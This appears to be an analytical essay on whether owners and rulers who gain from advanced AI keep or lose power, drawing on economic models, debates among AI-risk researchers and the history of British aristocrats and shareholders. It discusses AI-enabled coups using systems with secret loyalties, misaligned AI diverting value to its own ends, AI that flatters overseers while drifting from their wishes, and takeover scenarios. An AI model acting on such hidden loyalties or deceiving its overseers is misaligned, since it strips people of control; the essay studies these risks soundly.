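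AI hardware loses value much faster than that, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible, which would make the hurdle 33%. At that rate, nobody in the example would build even a second machine. But the example holds technology fixed, and better technology raises the return on every machine. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% once robots can build robots. Nobody knows whether returns would be high enough to make up for the hardware's loss of value.

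If Albrecht is right that the owners' share of income would level off, they would gain less, but with 70% of all income they would still be in a strong position. Levelling off would not spread ownership of the capital either. The philosopher Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928, and the economist Robert Becker proved in 1980, that in a simple economy that has stopped growing, the most patient households end up owning all the capital.

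### Work that people want other people to do

The forecast would face a more serious problem if labour kept its value. Albrecht objects in *You are not a horse* that predictions of worthless labour depend entirely on the assumption that AI will be a perfect substitute for people. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gives a historical reason to doubt those predictions. In 1810, 81% of American workers farmed. Two centuries later only about 1% did, and the rest had jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson predicts that people will keep paying for human company, art and imperfection because they come from humans.

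In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector. It covers concerts and any other goods or services that are worth more because a person took part. A doctor whose paperwork and test results all came from machines would belong to it if patients paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. In one experiment that Imas described to Patel in a 2026 interview, people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print when a person had made it than when AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, and the price of the AI-made print didn't change.

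Trammell took up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and he begins by making it stronger. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and *L* the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Yet if *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, the labour share ends up near 100%. Prices follow what one more unit is worth to buyers. When *K* is 1, people spend 9% of their money on human services. When *K* is 5, they spend 52%, and when it is 10, they spend 99%. By then they have more than enough machine-made goods, and another one is worth almost nothing.

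This example is weak because *K* stands for more and more of the same things, whereas people also invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Machines that could do research would invent things faster than people ever have.

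Human services also take up the customer's time. A concert takes an evening, and if a machine can offer a much better way to spend it, people may turn down the concert even when it is free. Some machine-made goods will stay scarce too, and there are others that people never have enough of. Countries at war buy weapons to have more than the enemy, and someone who wants to live for a thousand years will pay for medical research for a long time.

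Rich people today spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, which seems to support Imas. In an exchange that Imas published, Trammell replied that we can infer little about the future from this. An American on $40,000 today might have about forty times the average income in medieval England, but nobody could have predicted that American's spending by watching medieval lords. Recent US history supports Trammell. The country grew richer over recent decades, which should have shifted spending towards labour, but the labour share fell.

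The reply that matters most for the early winners is that if some owners tire of machine-made goods and others never do, those who never tire of them save more and end up with most of the wealth. Almost all spending then reflects what they want, which is machines. Imas answered that people do not usually want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, and that rich industrialists have tended to buy things and build libraries. But if wealth compounds for long enough, even a few exceptions would end up with most of it. Patel offered Mark Zuckerberg as an example of someone who hires dancers for a birthday party but leaves most of his fortune in Meta shares.

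Imas is right that nobody has measured how much people would pay for a human once machines could do everything else. If they would spend most of their income on this, owners would have to share their wealth with the people whose company they wanted. Trammell's case that people won't spend that much is persuasive but not conclusive, and wages could rise even if he is right. The labour share could also survive with hardly any change in who holds power, because, as the Forethought essay points out, a few star performers could keep it from vanishing while everyone else's pay shrank to almost nothing as a fraction of the economy.

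### Owners and rulers whose AI obeys them

Owners could still lose power if AI systems came to hold the wealth. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this would happen. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the clearest case that a small group of people would stay in charge, though he calls the notes very rough and wrote them after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

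An AI system that cannot own anything has no income, so its owner receives the income from whatever it produces. If the law let AI systems earn wages, firms could copy the systems cheaply, and competition among the copies would drive their wages down towards the cost of running them. If the wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people.

Competition might force owners to stop supervising their AI systems, but Davidson sees no reason it would force them to give up the profits. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and never look at what it does. In the imaginary investment firm, the owners would still receive the profits after they could no longer follow the agents' decisions. Similarly, a reader commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper argued that shareholders do well even though they have little idea what their companies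 are doing and many chief executives don't understand most of it either.

On this view, people can have power over something they don't understand, as long as it keeps giving them what they want. That seems right but incomplete, because shareholders also rely on auditors, courts and rival bidders to notice when a company stops serving them. The comparison with shareholders is reassuring only if someone can still do this when AI runs the companies.

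Davidson makes a similar argument about states. A few countries and a few AI companies would lead, and perhaps dozens of people would run them. If those people had AI aligned with their own wishes, it would warn them truthfully that they were about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would then keep competing, and he thinks so small a group could probably reach an agreement.

He agrees that everybody else could lose. For the reasons Drago and Laine give, power could shift to capital owners, executives and officials without anyone plotting to take it. He therefore thinks the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either end in power concentration or depend on misaligned AI.

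Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even after researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Misaligned AI could also leave every human without power, but he counts that outcome as a misalignment catastrophe, so someone could accept his estimate and still expect the early winners to lose their power.

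### Whether anyone could take the winnings away

Owners need the law to recognise what they own. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and the property laws of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection at greater length in his reply, *Dos Capital*. He grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows by "basic math", but only if humans still hold most of the capital, can still make sensible decisions about it, and find their claims respected however large they grow. He doubts each of these conditions. Jan Kulveit, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), thinks economists often make this kind of mistake by changing a few numbers in their models while assuming that society keeps its basic structure.

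Yet a change in property law might not end the concentration of power. If a government seized the robot factories, its leaders would gain what the shareholders lost, and power might become even more concentrated. If voters shared out the factories, power would spread, but many people would still have it. All humans would lose power at once only if AI systems took the property for themselves or stopped acting on human instructions. Thompson finds it more realistic that such capable AI would escape human control, but that is an objection to the assumption that AI is aligned, not to the economics.

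Taxation is the peaceful way to take the early winners' gains. Trammell and Patel think that a steep worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. A democracy might find such a tax easier to justify than today's taxes, because it would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners could move their capital to countries with lower taxes, and higher returns would let them do it faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, and in less than a year if the return is 100%.

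Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax could backfire while people still work for a living, because savers who earned less after tax would build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines would earn lower wages. Zvi thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable in so rich an economy. That may well be true. Thompson asks why anyone should care who owns the robots if every material want is met. One reason is that people who live comfortably on a payment from the owners have no power over them if they cannot make the owners keep paying.

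Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might still have the power to make the owners share, because they could do damage, for instance with engineered viruses. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit objected that such weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state run by machines, and that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people around. His objection is convincing. He was warning that all humans could lose, but his objection also supports the case that a small group who commanded the machines would be very hard to dislodge.

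### Seizing power with AI

A small group could also take power quickly, without first building up wealth. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters who had AI systems to fight and run the ministries would not depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse.

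Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways this could happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to the leader. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Those systems would seem to obey the army until the day of the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match.

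A coup could happen while most people still had jobs, and without a high capital share or a patient investor, if AI had become good enough at the particular work a coup requires. Davidson worries more about coups than about the slow route because they would leave power in even fewer hands. The slow route could also make a coup easier, since a government that has already replaced most of its soldiers and clerks with AI to save money has fewer people left who could refuse an order.

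Whoever took power this way might hold it more securely than past dictators, who had to keep generals and police chiefs loyal. But they would have to trust the AI completely. One reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotter would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI in check. The same reader noted that if the AI did hand power back to the plotter, this would be some evidence that alignment had worked, but that evidence would come only after the coup.

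## The case that the early winners lose power too

Anyone who gains power by delegating to AI then depends on AI systems to keep it. Some writers expect the early winners to lose power because of this dependence. They think competition would force owners and rulers to check their AI systems less and less, until they could no longer change what the systems did, even if no system ever rebelled.

Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known argument of this kind. They conclude that all humans could lose power, but several steps in their argument apply only to workers and citizens.

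### Whom the argument reaches

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two things keep economies, states and cultures in line with what people want: deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and dependence on human work. They think the dependence matters more. This part of the argument applies to everyone. Even a billionaire lives in an economy arranged around human customers, whose spending makes up about 70% of US GDP.

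Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people. Workers lose their spending power along with their wages, and they can no longer threaten to strike. Owners lose neither kind of influence, so the argument up to this point implies that they gain.

Owners would be affected because AI would take over decisions as well as labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to choose investments, suppliers and staff, too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Firms that insisted on strict oversight would fall behind. This is a reason to think owners would stop directing their firms, but they could still receive the profits. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves and that AI will control a growing share of resources, but they barely explain how AI systems would come to own anything.

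The argument about the state hardly applies to rulers. A government that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to listen to them, which makes its leaders stronger. Kulveit and colleagues even list this among the reasons governments will adopt AI, since AI officials don't defy orders or build rival power bases if leaders can control them.

Kulveit and colleagues mention politicians among the losers only briefly, when they describe big decisions becoming "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". In the extreme version, the state pursues its own survival and treats human decision-making as a security risk. That would include rulers' decisions, but they don't say why rulers would order their own removal. The closest they come to an explanation is that countries relying on human judgement in defence or economic planning could lose out to countries that hand more of it to AI.

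AI would also follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do, and these incentives constrain owners as well as everyone else. A media owner may dislike clickbait, and viewers may regret watching it, but an owner who stops making it loses the audience to a competitor who continues. Kulveit and colleagues add that trouble in the economy, culture or the state can spread to the other two, and conclude that humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They argue this fully only for workers and citizens. They show owners losing control over what their businesses do while keeping their income, and they mostly assert that rulers would lose power.

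### Rivals who check less

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, defended the argument in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). He expects people to lose their roles even in a society that would much rather keep humans in them. Once machines perform surgery better than surgeons, a hospital that lets a human operate will look as irresponsible as one that lets a visiting child operate. Shareholders could take a similar view of a board that insisted on approving every deal.

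Governments compete too. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began to educate its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-educated soldiers. The elites resisted but gave in because Prussia had to compete with other states. Duvenaud thinks competition could also have the opposite effect and push states to stop investing in their citizens. The example also shows powerful people accepting a change they didn't want, although Prussia kept its monarchy until 1918.

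*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which company directors lose control. It begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that leave more decisions to people take longer to close deals and fall behind.

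In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms are in materials, property, construction and utilities. They trade more and more with one another and with robot factories, until the group, which Critch calls a production web, can keep going without outside input. One firm in the web develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

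The firms sell people so many very cheap goods that few have cause to complain. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay each other in digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace the payments. The courts don't intervene, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. The directors remain on their boards, but they can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everybody is sure that the companies are working against human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The story ends in human extinction, as the machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

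Critch varies the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate fast enough to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if the person in front changes or somebody wanders off for a minute. On this view, fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough.

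The directors gain at first, when software replaces their staff, and lose later, when they can no longer follow what it does. Critch describes the firms as roughly maximising production, with their real objectives hidden in trained networks. But he doesn't explain why firms that once worked for their shareholders would end up this way, which is the step that matters most for the directors.

Critch gave a more detailed account in response to critics. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the directors' wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind. The directors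 give up control through a series of choices that each seem sensible at the time.

### How fast careful firms could shrink

A simple calculation shows what such competition could do. Suppose that firms with strict human oversight make up 90% of the economy and firms with light oversight the other 10%. If the firms with light oversight grow faster by *g* a year, compounding continuously, the strict firms' share after *t* years is

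9 ÷ (9 + e^(*g* × *t*))

With a gap of 5 percentage points, *g* is 0.05. The two groups are the same size when e^(0.05 × *t*) equals 9, which takes about 44 years. After about 88 years, the strict firms have 10% of the economy.

| Growth gap per year | Strict firms fall to 50% | Strict firms fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 220 years | 439 years |
| 5 percentage points | 44 years | 88 years |
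| 20 percentage points | 11 years | 22 years |

This can happen without any strict firm failing. If strict firms grow by 3% a year and the others by 8%, the strict firms are about 14 times their original size after 88 years. Their owners would be far richer and still in charge of their own firms, but would have little say in the economy as a whole.

The most important assumption is that oversight stays costly. If AI systems became good at checking other AI systems, the gap would narrow. If it started at 5 points but halved every ten years, the strict firms' share would never fall below about 81%. Whether the gap lasts therefore matters more than how large it is at the start. If AI did the checking, though, owners would have to trust that AI.

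The model also assumes that careless firms have no more disasters than careful ones. If blunders by unsupervised agents destroyed an extra 5% of careless firms' value every year, those firms would lose their advantage. The model leaves out laws that require oversight, which could stop the shift, and strict firms that relax their own rules to compete, which would speed it up.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the firms with light oversight still have owners. The model predicts that most of the economy would end up in firms that nobody checks closely, but not that those firms would stop paying their shareholders. Paying them would slow growth only slightly. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, most firms reinvest 99% of that income, and one group reinvests only 95% and pays out the rest. That group would grow 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly, and its share of the economy would take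 about 550 years to fall from 90% to 50%. Competition is therefore a much better reason to expect owners to lose oversight than to expect them to lose their income.

Some owners might also knowingly trade away their later power. Another of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects leaders to accept bargains that make them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI act without constraint. Each bargain would put pressure on other leaders, who need power now to have any later. Davidson replied that a leader could instead hand power to an AI that represented the leader's interests. The co-author answered that this might not be available on the same terms, because an AI that represented those interests less faithfully could be more competitive.

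### AI that serves the institution

In his reply, Kulveit disputes Davidson's picture of a few dozen people in control of the leading states and AI companies. He argues that the person nominally in charge of a large organisation is often closer to its servant than its master, as the British king is. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution's interests, which may differ from its leader's.

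Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary investment firm wants to close a profitable line of business because it harms people. The AI agents work for the firm, so they calculate the loss, inform the board and prepare a list of possible successors. Human staff might do the same today, but some might take the chief executive's side.

Kulveit's argument is strongest when applied to governments. An AI system that obeyed the US president personally would concentrate power in one person and turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that. If the system instead served the state in general, no particular person could redirect it, and people in office would sign whatever it prepared, so everyone would lose power, including those officials.

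Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee that they would lose power and change the system's goals. This is a good objection for a company with a controlling founder, who could order engineers to retrain the system. It is less convincing for a republic, because the safeguards that stop a president from taking over the state's AI would also stop a president from correcting it alone.

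He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. This exposes a gap in Kulveit's argument. A constitution lets voters and legislators change what the state does, so an AI system faithful to the constitution would change course after an election. Many people would then share control, with no need for a dictator. For everyone to lose power, the system would have to serve something else, such as the state's size or survival, against the wishes of those entitled to direct it. Institutions run only by humans sometimes drift like this. Duvenaud gives the example of companies, which grow more bureaucratic with age even though everyone inside can see it happening.

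In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud describes politicians who gradually pass on whatever their AI advisers suggest. He thinks many will promise to keep humans in charge but find no workable way to do it, because the measures that would slow automation cost too much. In his view, competition would also push any party in power to restrict citizens. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and could spend their days protesting, a government might decide it couldn't tolerate the disruption. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to leave a government no choice.

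Much of this again concerns citizens rather than rulers. A prime minister who feels forced to ban protests has lost a choice but still holds power over the protesters. Duvenaud also expects governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted versions, which would help rulers stay in power. He says it matters little to him whether a human or an AI is at the top, and that a human dictator who no longer needed citizens would frighten him too. That is a serious worry about power concentration, but it doesn't imply that the early winners lose power.

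### What the powerful come to want

Owners and rulers could also keep their formal power but use it for ends they had learned from AI systems to want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas and customs compete and survive by spreading. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex and did not last. If machines did the work and the fighting, a society could hold ruinous beliefs for much longer before suffering the consequences. The argument applies to rulers as much as to anyone, and Davidson accepts it.

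He doubts that AI-made culture would turn against people who still had money. He expects they would pay for films, books and advice that were good for them, and that anyone the machines exploited would do visibly badly and lose influence. Kulveit replied that economists take people's wants as given, whereas culture largely creates them. He gave the example of Elon Musk, whose opinions he thinks are often shaped by anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments. He estimates that Musk is more than ten million times richer than those people.

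The example shows that money doesn't protect people from influence, but it is weaker evidence that being influenced makes them lose power. Davidson answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that the ideas that were bad for him have generally reduced his influence, as the theory of self-correction would predict. A reader of Davidson's notes added that even if groups that favoured AI paid for 99% of AI-made content, the other 1% might be almost as engaging, and people could choose it if they liked its message better.

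Duvenaud's most concrete case comes from August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o as it released GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested too strongly for the company to ignore. Nobody had planned this attachment, and it led people to demand computing power for a particular AI. Duvenaud grants that this was not disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. It was a small defeat for OpenAI, an early winner, but the company gave way to its human customers rather than to an AI.

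He expects such attachments to matter more as AI systems become more charming and useful. People could come to believe that AI systems deserve rights and property, perhaps more than humans do. He imagines a distant future in which a family lives in luxury on an acre of land and the rest of society considers this "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. He compares this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

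Wiblin objected that there is so much more land and energy in space that leaving people part of the Earth would mean giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud replied that somebody would need the authority to promise people that land on everyone's behalf. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city, for example, are safe if one government protects the forest, but otherwise each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of it.

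He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which owners end up without even a small income. He estimated a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, but that figure includes other kinds of AI disaster. He thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends with something faster, such as a coup. In that case, some early winners would lose their power to an even smaller group of people, or to AI systems that seized it, before the gradual process finished.

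### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of this story need misaligned AI for everyone to lose power. To test the story, he built the strongest version he could in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He left out an initial stage in which a small elite disempowers everyone else, because he found it hard to argue that the elite would then lose power too. In his version, power stays fairly widely spread among humans while they all lose influence together, so few of them gain power before losing it.

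He imagines about 20 leading AI developers, hundreds of companies that adapt their systems for customers, and several competing blocs of countries. The AI systems don't try to seize power, but they have their own preferences and pursue them when they can get away with it. People use the systems anyway because that is the best way to get ahead of others, and their beliefs shift to justify it. If an AI prefers to make paperclips, people say it isn't their place to judge. They say they don't care what happens in 20 years, and they prefer AI systems that play down the danger.

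A few people see what is happening, but they can keep their share of wealth only by using the same systems. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use an AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own ends and gives them the rest. In this scenario, owners would lose most of their income without any court or government taking their property. They would also stay alive and comfortable, which weakens their selfish reasons to stop.

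Davidson found this coherent but unlikely on such a scale. He especially doubted that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because developers could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. Those researchers would fix it if they were faithful enough to their developers, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. His best answer to his own objection was that the problem might get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and take on more complicated work.

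Davidson then considered a scenario in which developers know how to make AI that is truthful and serves its user's long-term interests, but don't sell it because customers prefer flattery and honest systems embarrass their makers. A company that won't admit this even to itself could leave its own owners and staff without honest advice. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not a large danger. He reasoned that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and that companies could keep honest systems for their own use.

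The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument works if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts among those wants in a way that isn't terrible. If the word means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that only misaligned AI could disempower everyone. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies and states, which can be misaligned with people even when each AI system follows its instructions.

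The production web story has the same ambiguity. Critch considered the automated chief executive fairly well aligned with the board because it followed the order to move faster. Critics replied that a system that keeps its directors content while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Both sides could accept the same story and still disagree about whether better alignment research would have prevented the outcome.

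Even when Davidson considered Kulveit's weaker standard, under which AI satisfies its developer, he worried much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He expects an AI that meets this standard to warn a president or shareholder who is about to lose control. By Kulveit's argument, however, the AI might work for the state or the company rather than for the president or shareholder, and even those who were warned might be unable to act without falling behind.

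## Whether owning wealth or holding office keeps giving control

Davidson expects people who own AI systems or hold office over them to stay in charge, provided the systems do what those people want. Kulveit expects people to keep their titles after losing the power that came with them. Evidence from AI can't settle this yet. But landowners, kings and shareholders have all depended on other people to turn wealth or office into control, and their history gives some idea of when that works.

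### Landowners and the Industrial Revolution

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares future owners of capital with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even though factories, canals and railways needed huge investments and people who already had capital seemed best placed to profit. Millidge thinks the same could happen to humans who own everything at the start of an AI boom, even if the boom stays peaceful.

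One reason is that the form of capital changed. Farmland gave steady, modest returns, while a mill could earn far more, and its owner could build another. Owning today's assets likewise wouldn't guarantee a share in whatever assets AI creates. Index funds wouldn't guarantee one either, because they mostly track established companies, and in an economic revolution most of the growth comes from new ones. Many new firms also need little outside money. An early industrialist might buy one mill with a small loan and pay for the next out of profits.

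Landlords also became worse at capturing what other people produced. A landlord knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the tenant's surplus. He couldn't tell how much a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest of the profit. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own wealth in the same way.

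Even small losses of wealth to AI systems add up if they recur. If humans lose 1% of their remaining share of all wealth in each round of growth, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99^*n* of its starting level, which falls to half after 69 rounds. If they lose half in each round, they have an eighth left after three. Such losses would also shrink the share held by the patient investors whom Trammell and Patel expect to end up with nearly everything.

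But this calculation assumes that wealth leaks in only one direction. Suppose humans lose a fraction *a* of their share in each round, and AI systems lose a fraction *b* of theirs back to humans through taxes, rents and fees. The human share then settles at

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 1% and *b* is 9%, humans keep 90% of all wealth indefinitely. Their share falls to zero only if no wealth flows back to them. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power and thinks governments will probably pass a large surplus on to people. If governments did this by taxing AI-held wealth, the decline he predicts could stop well before humans became a minor force.

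The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, the industrialists were people with the same right to own property as the landlords, whereas an AI system that legally belongs to someone can't build up its own fortune unless it hides the money or the law changes. Second, the landlords held the old kind of capital, like someone today who owns farms and shops, but the owners of AI firms and data centres already hold the new kind, which puts them closer to the first mill owners.

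### Whether the aristocrats grew poorer

British landowners with more than about 10,000 acres strengthened their position during the first phase of industrialisation, partly at the expense of smaller landowners, according to the historian Evans. In the 1870s, a century after the first water-powered cotton mills, the government ordered a survey to disprove the claim that only 30,000 people owned most of the land. The survey found that the number was much smaller, as the history blog richardjohnbr (2008) recounts. Historians usually say that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land.

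Cheap imported food then pushed down farm prices, and farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value by the early twentieth century. Peers' fortunes did not follow land prices, according to Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, which used probate records of what 3,074 hereditary peers left when they died. Historians had long thought that the fall in land values ruined the aristocracy, but peers' fortunes began to shrink only after the First World War, around the time the top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40%. The median peer continued to leave more than £1 million in 2018 prices.

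British peers' fortunes fell along with those of the rest of the rich, perhaps somewhat faster. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of personal wealth at the start of the twentieth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. In most years the average peer was still several times richer than the average member of the richest 1%.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which also uses probate records, dates the serious decline in aristocratic wealth to the Second World War. It finds that the old landed families' wealth began to decline earlier, but the fortunes of businessmen who had recently become peers obscured this in the overall figures. From the 1980s, peers' estates recovered to Victorian levels in purchasing power, but not relative to the country's wealth.

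Bond and Morton's records leave out land that families held in legal settlements, which tied up most of the great estates, so it is less surprising that the fortunes they measured did not follow land prices. They reply that income from settled land would have ended up in a peer's personal wealth. Rothery's study of three English counties between 1870 and 1935 found that the gentry, who were smaller landowners, also adapted well.

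So most aristocrats did not become poor, but industrialists and others overtook them. Many landed families seem to have bought shares and joined the industrial rich. Both groups then lost ground to the rest of the population.

British aristocrats lost far more political power than money. A few established families dominated the House of Commons in the nineteenth century, according to Van Coppenolle's *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*. About 12% of men could vote before the reform of 1832, about 55% after 1884, and all from 1918. The Parliament Act of 1911 curbed the House of Lords' power to delay or reject laws. A 1999 law removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the Lords, according to O'Grady's history of the chamber. In March 2026, Parliament passed a bill to remove the rest, History Today reports.

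The House of Lords lost much of its power in 1911, before peers' fortunes began to shrink, and governments that answered to a wider electorate then taxed those fortunes heavily. This order fits poorly with Millidge's view that better investments broke the aristocracy, because its wealth should then have gone before its political power. Industry did weaken the aristocrats, but mainly by creating the towns and the working class that demanded the vote.

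Those people had leverage. Aidt and Franck found in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part in the outcome of the Commons vote on parliamentary reform in March 1831. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that elites in several countries extended the vote because they feared revolution. If AI took over the work and the fighting, citizens would have much less leverage over the owners of AI than they had over the landlords. British history therefore gives some support to the forecast of power concentration, even though the aristocrats lost.

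Britain may be an unusually gentle case. When Millidge posted *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Another replied that this counts only the survivors and asked what had become of the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Russia's nobles lost their land outright in the revolution of 1917, though there, too, it went to other humans.

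### Kings who no longer rule

Kulveit gives the British king as an example of a leader who is closer to a servant than a master. Formally, the king appoints the prime minister, summons Parliament and approves every law. The constitutional scholars Hazell and Morris (2019) conclude that the monarch has no political power and that these personal powers have almost entirely disappeared. No monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708, according to the Institute for Government.

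An obvious reply to Kulveit is that British kings lost their power through revolt and the threat of it. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and its supporters tried and beheaded him in 1649. In 1688, James II fled after many of his officers deserted to William of Orange. The 1689 Bill of Rights barred monarchs from raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of an uprising or coup as a check on autocrats, and they expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest. A king with an army of obedient machines would have had less to fear than Charles or James. Several monarchs who still govern, including those of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, have oil revenue and need little from taxpayers.

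The British Crown lost some of its power without a revolt. In 1834, William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government. The new prime minister, Robert Peel, could not win enough votes in the Commons, and Melbourne was back in office about five months later. William still had the legal power to choose ministers, but they could no longer govern without the support of the Commons, which controlled taxes and spending.

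The power William lost went to politicians and voters. The Merovingian kings of the Franks are a closer example of rulers who lost power by delegating it. By about 700, they had left war and government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. In 751, without a popular revolt, one of these mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the last Merovingian and became king. But Pepin wanted the throne for his own family, so he resembles a misaligned AI system, which Davidson already accepts is a danger. In neither monarchy did a ruler lose power to a servant that had no aims of its own.

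### Shareholders and managers

For about a century, shareholders have owned large companies without fully controlling them. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest US companies outside finance. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's total wealth, no shareholder owned enough to control the company. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T, for example, owned less than 1%. The managers of these companies in effect chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them, and most shareholders had too little at stake to spend time checking on managers.

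Economists call it an agency problem when one party acts for another but has different interests and better information. Millidge thinks this problem already leaves owners with little more than protection against the worst abuses.

Shareholders have more power than that. They elect directors, vote on mergers and can sue directors who enrich themselves. They can also sell their shares to a bidder who plans to sack the managers. In 2021, the investment fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, persuaded enough other shareholders to replace three of the company's directors. But the fund needed the votes of much larger investors, so scattered owners can control a company only if somebody organises them.

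Owners who lost day-to-day control of their companies have not usually lost the profits. In 1983, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland examined evidence from the period Berle and Means had studied and found little sign that manager-controlled companies earned less or paid their executives more. This fits Davidson's view that owners can stop supervising a business and still receive its income.

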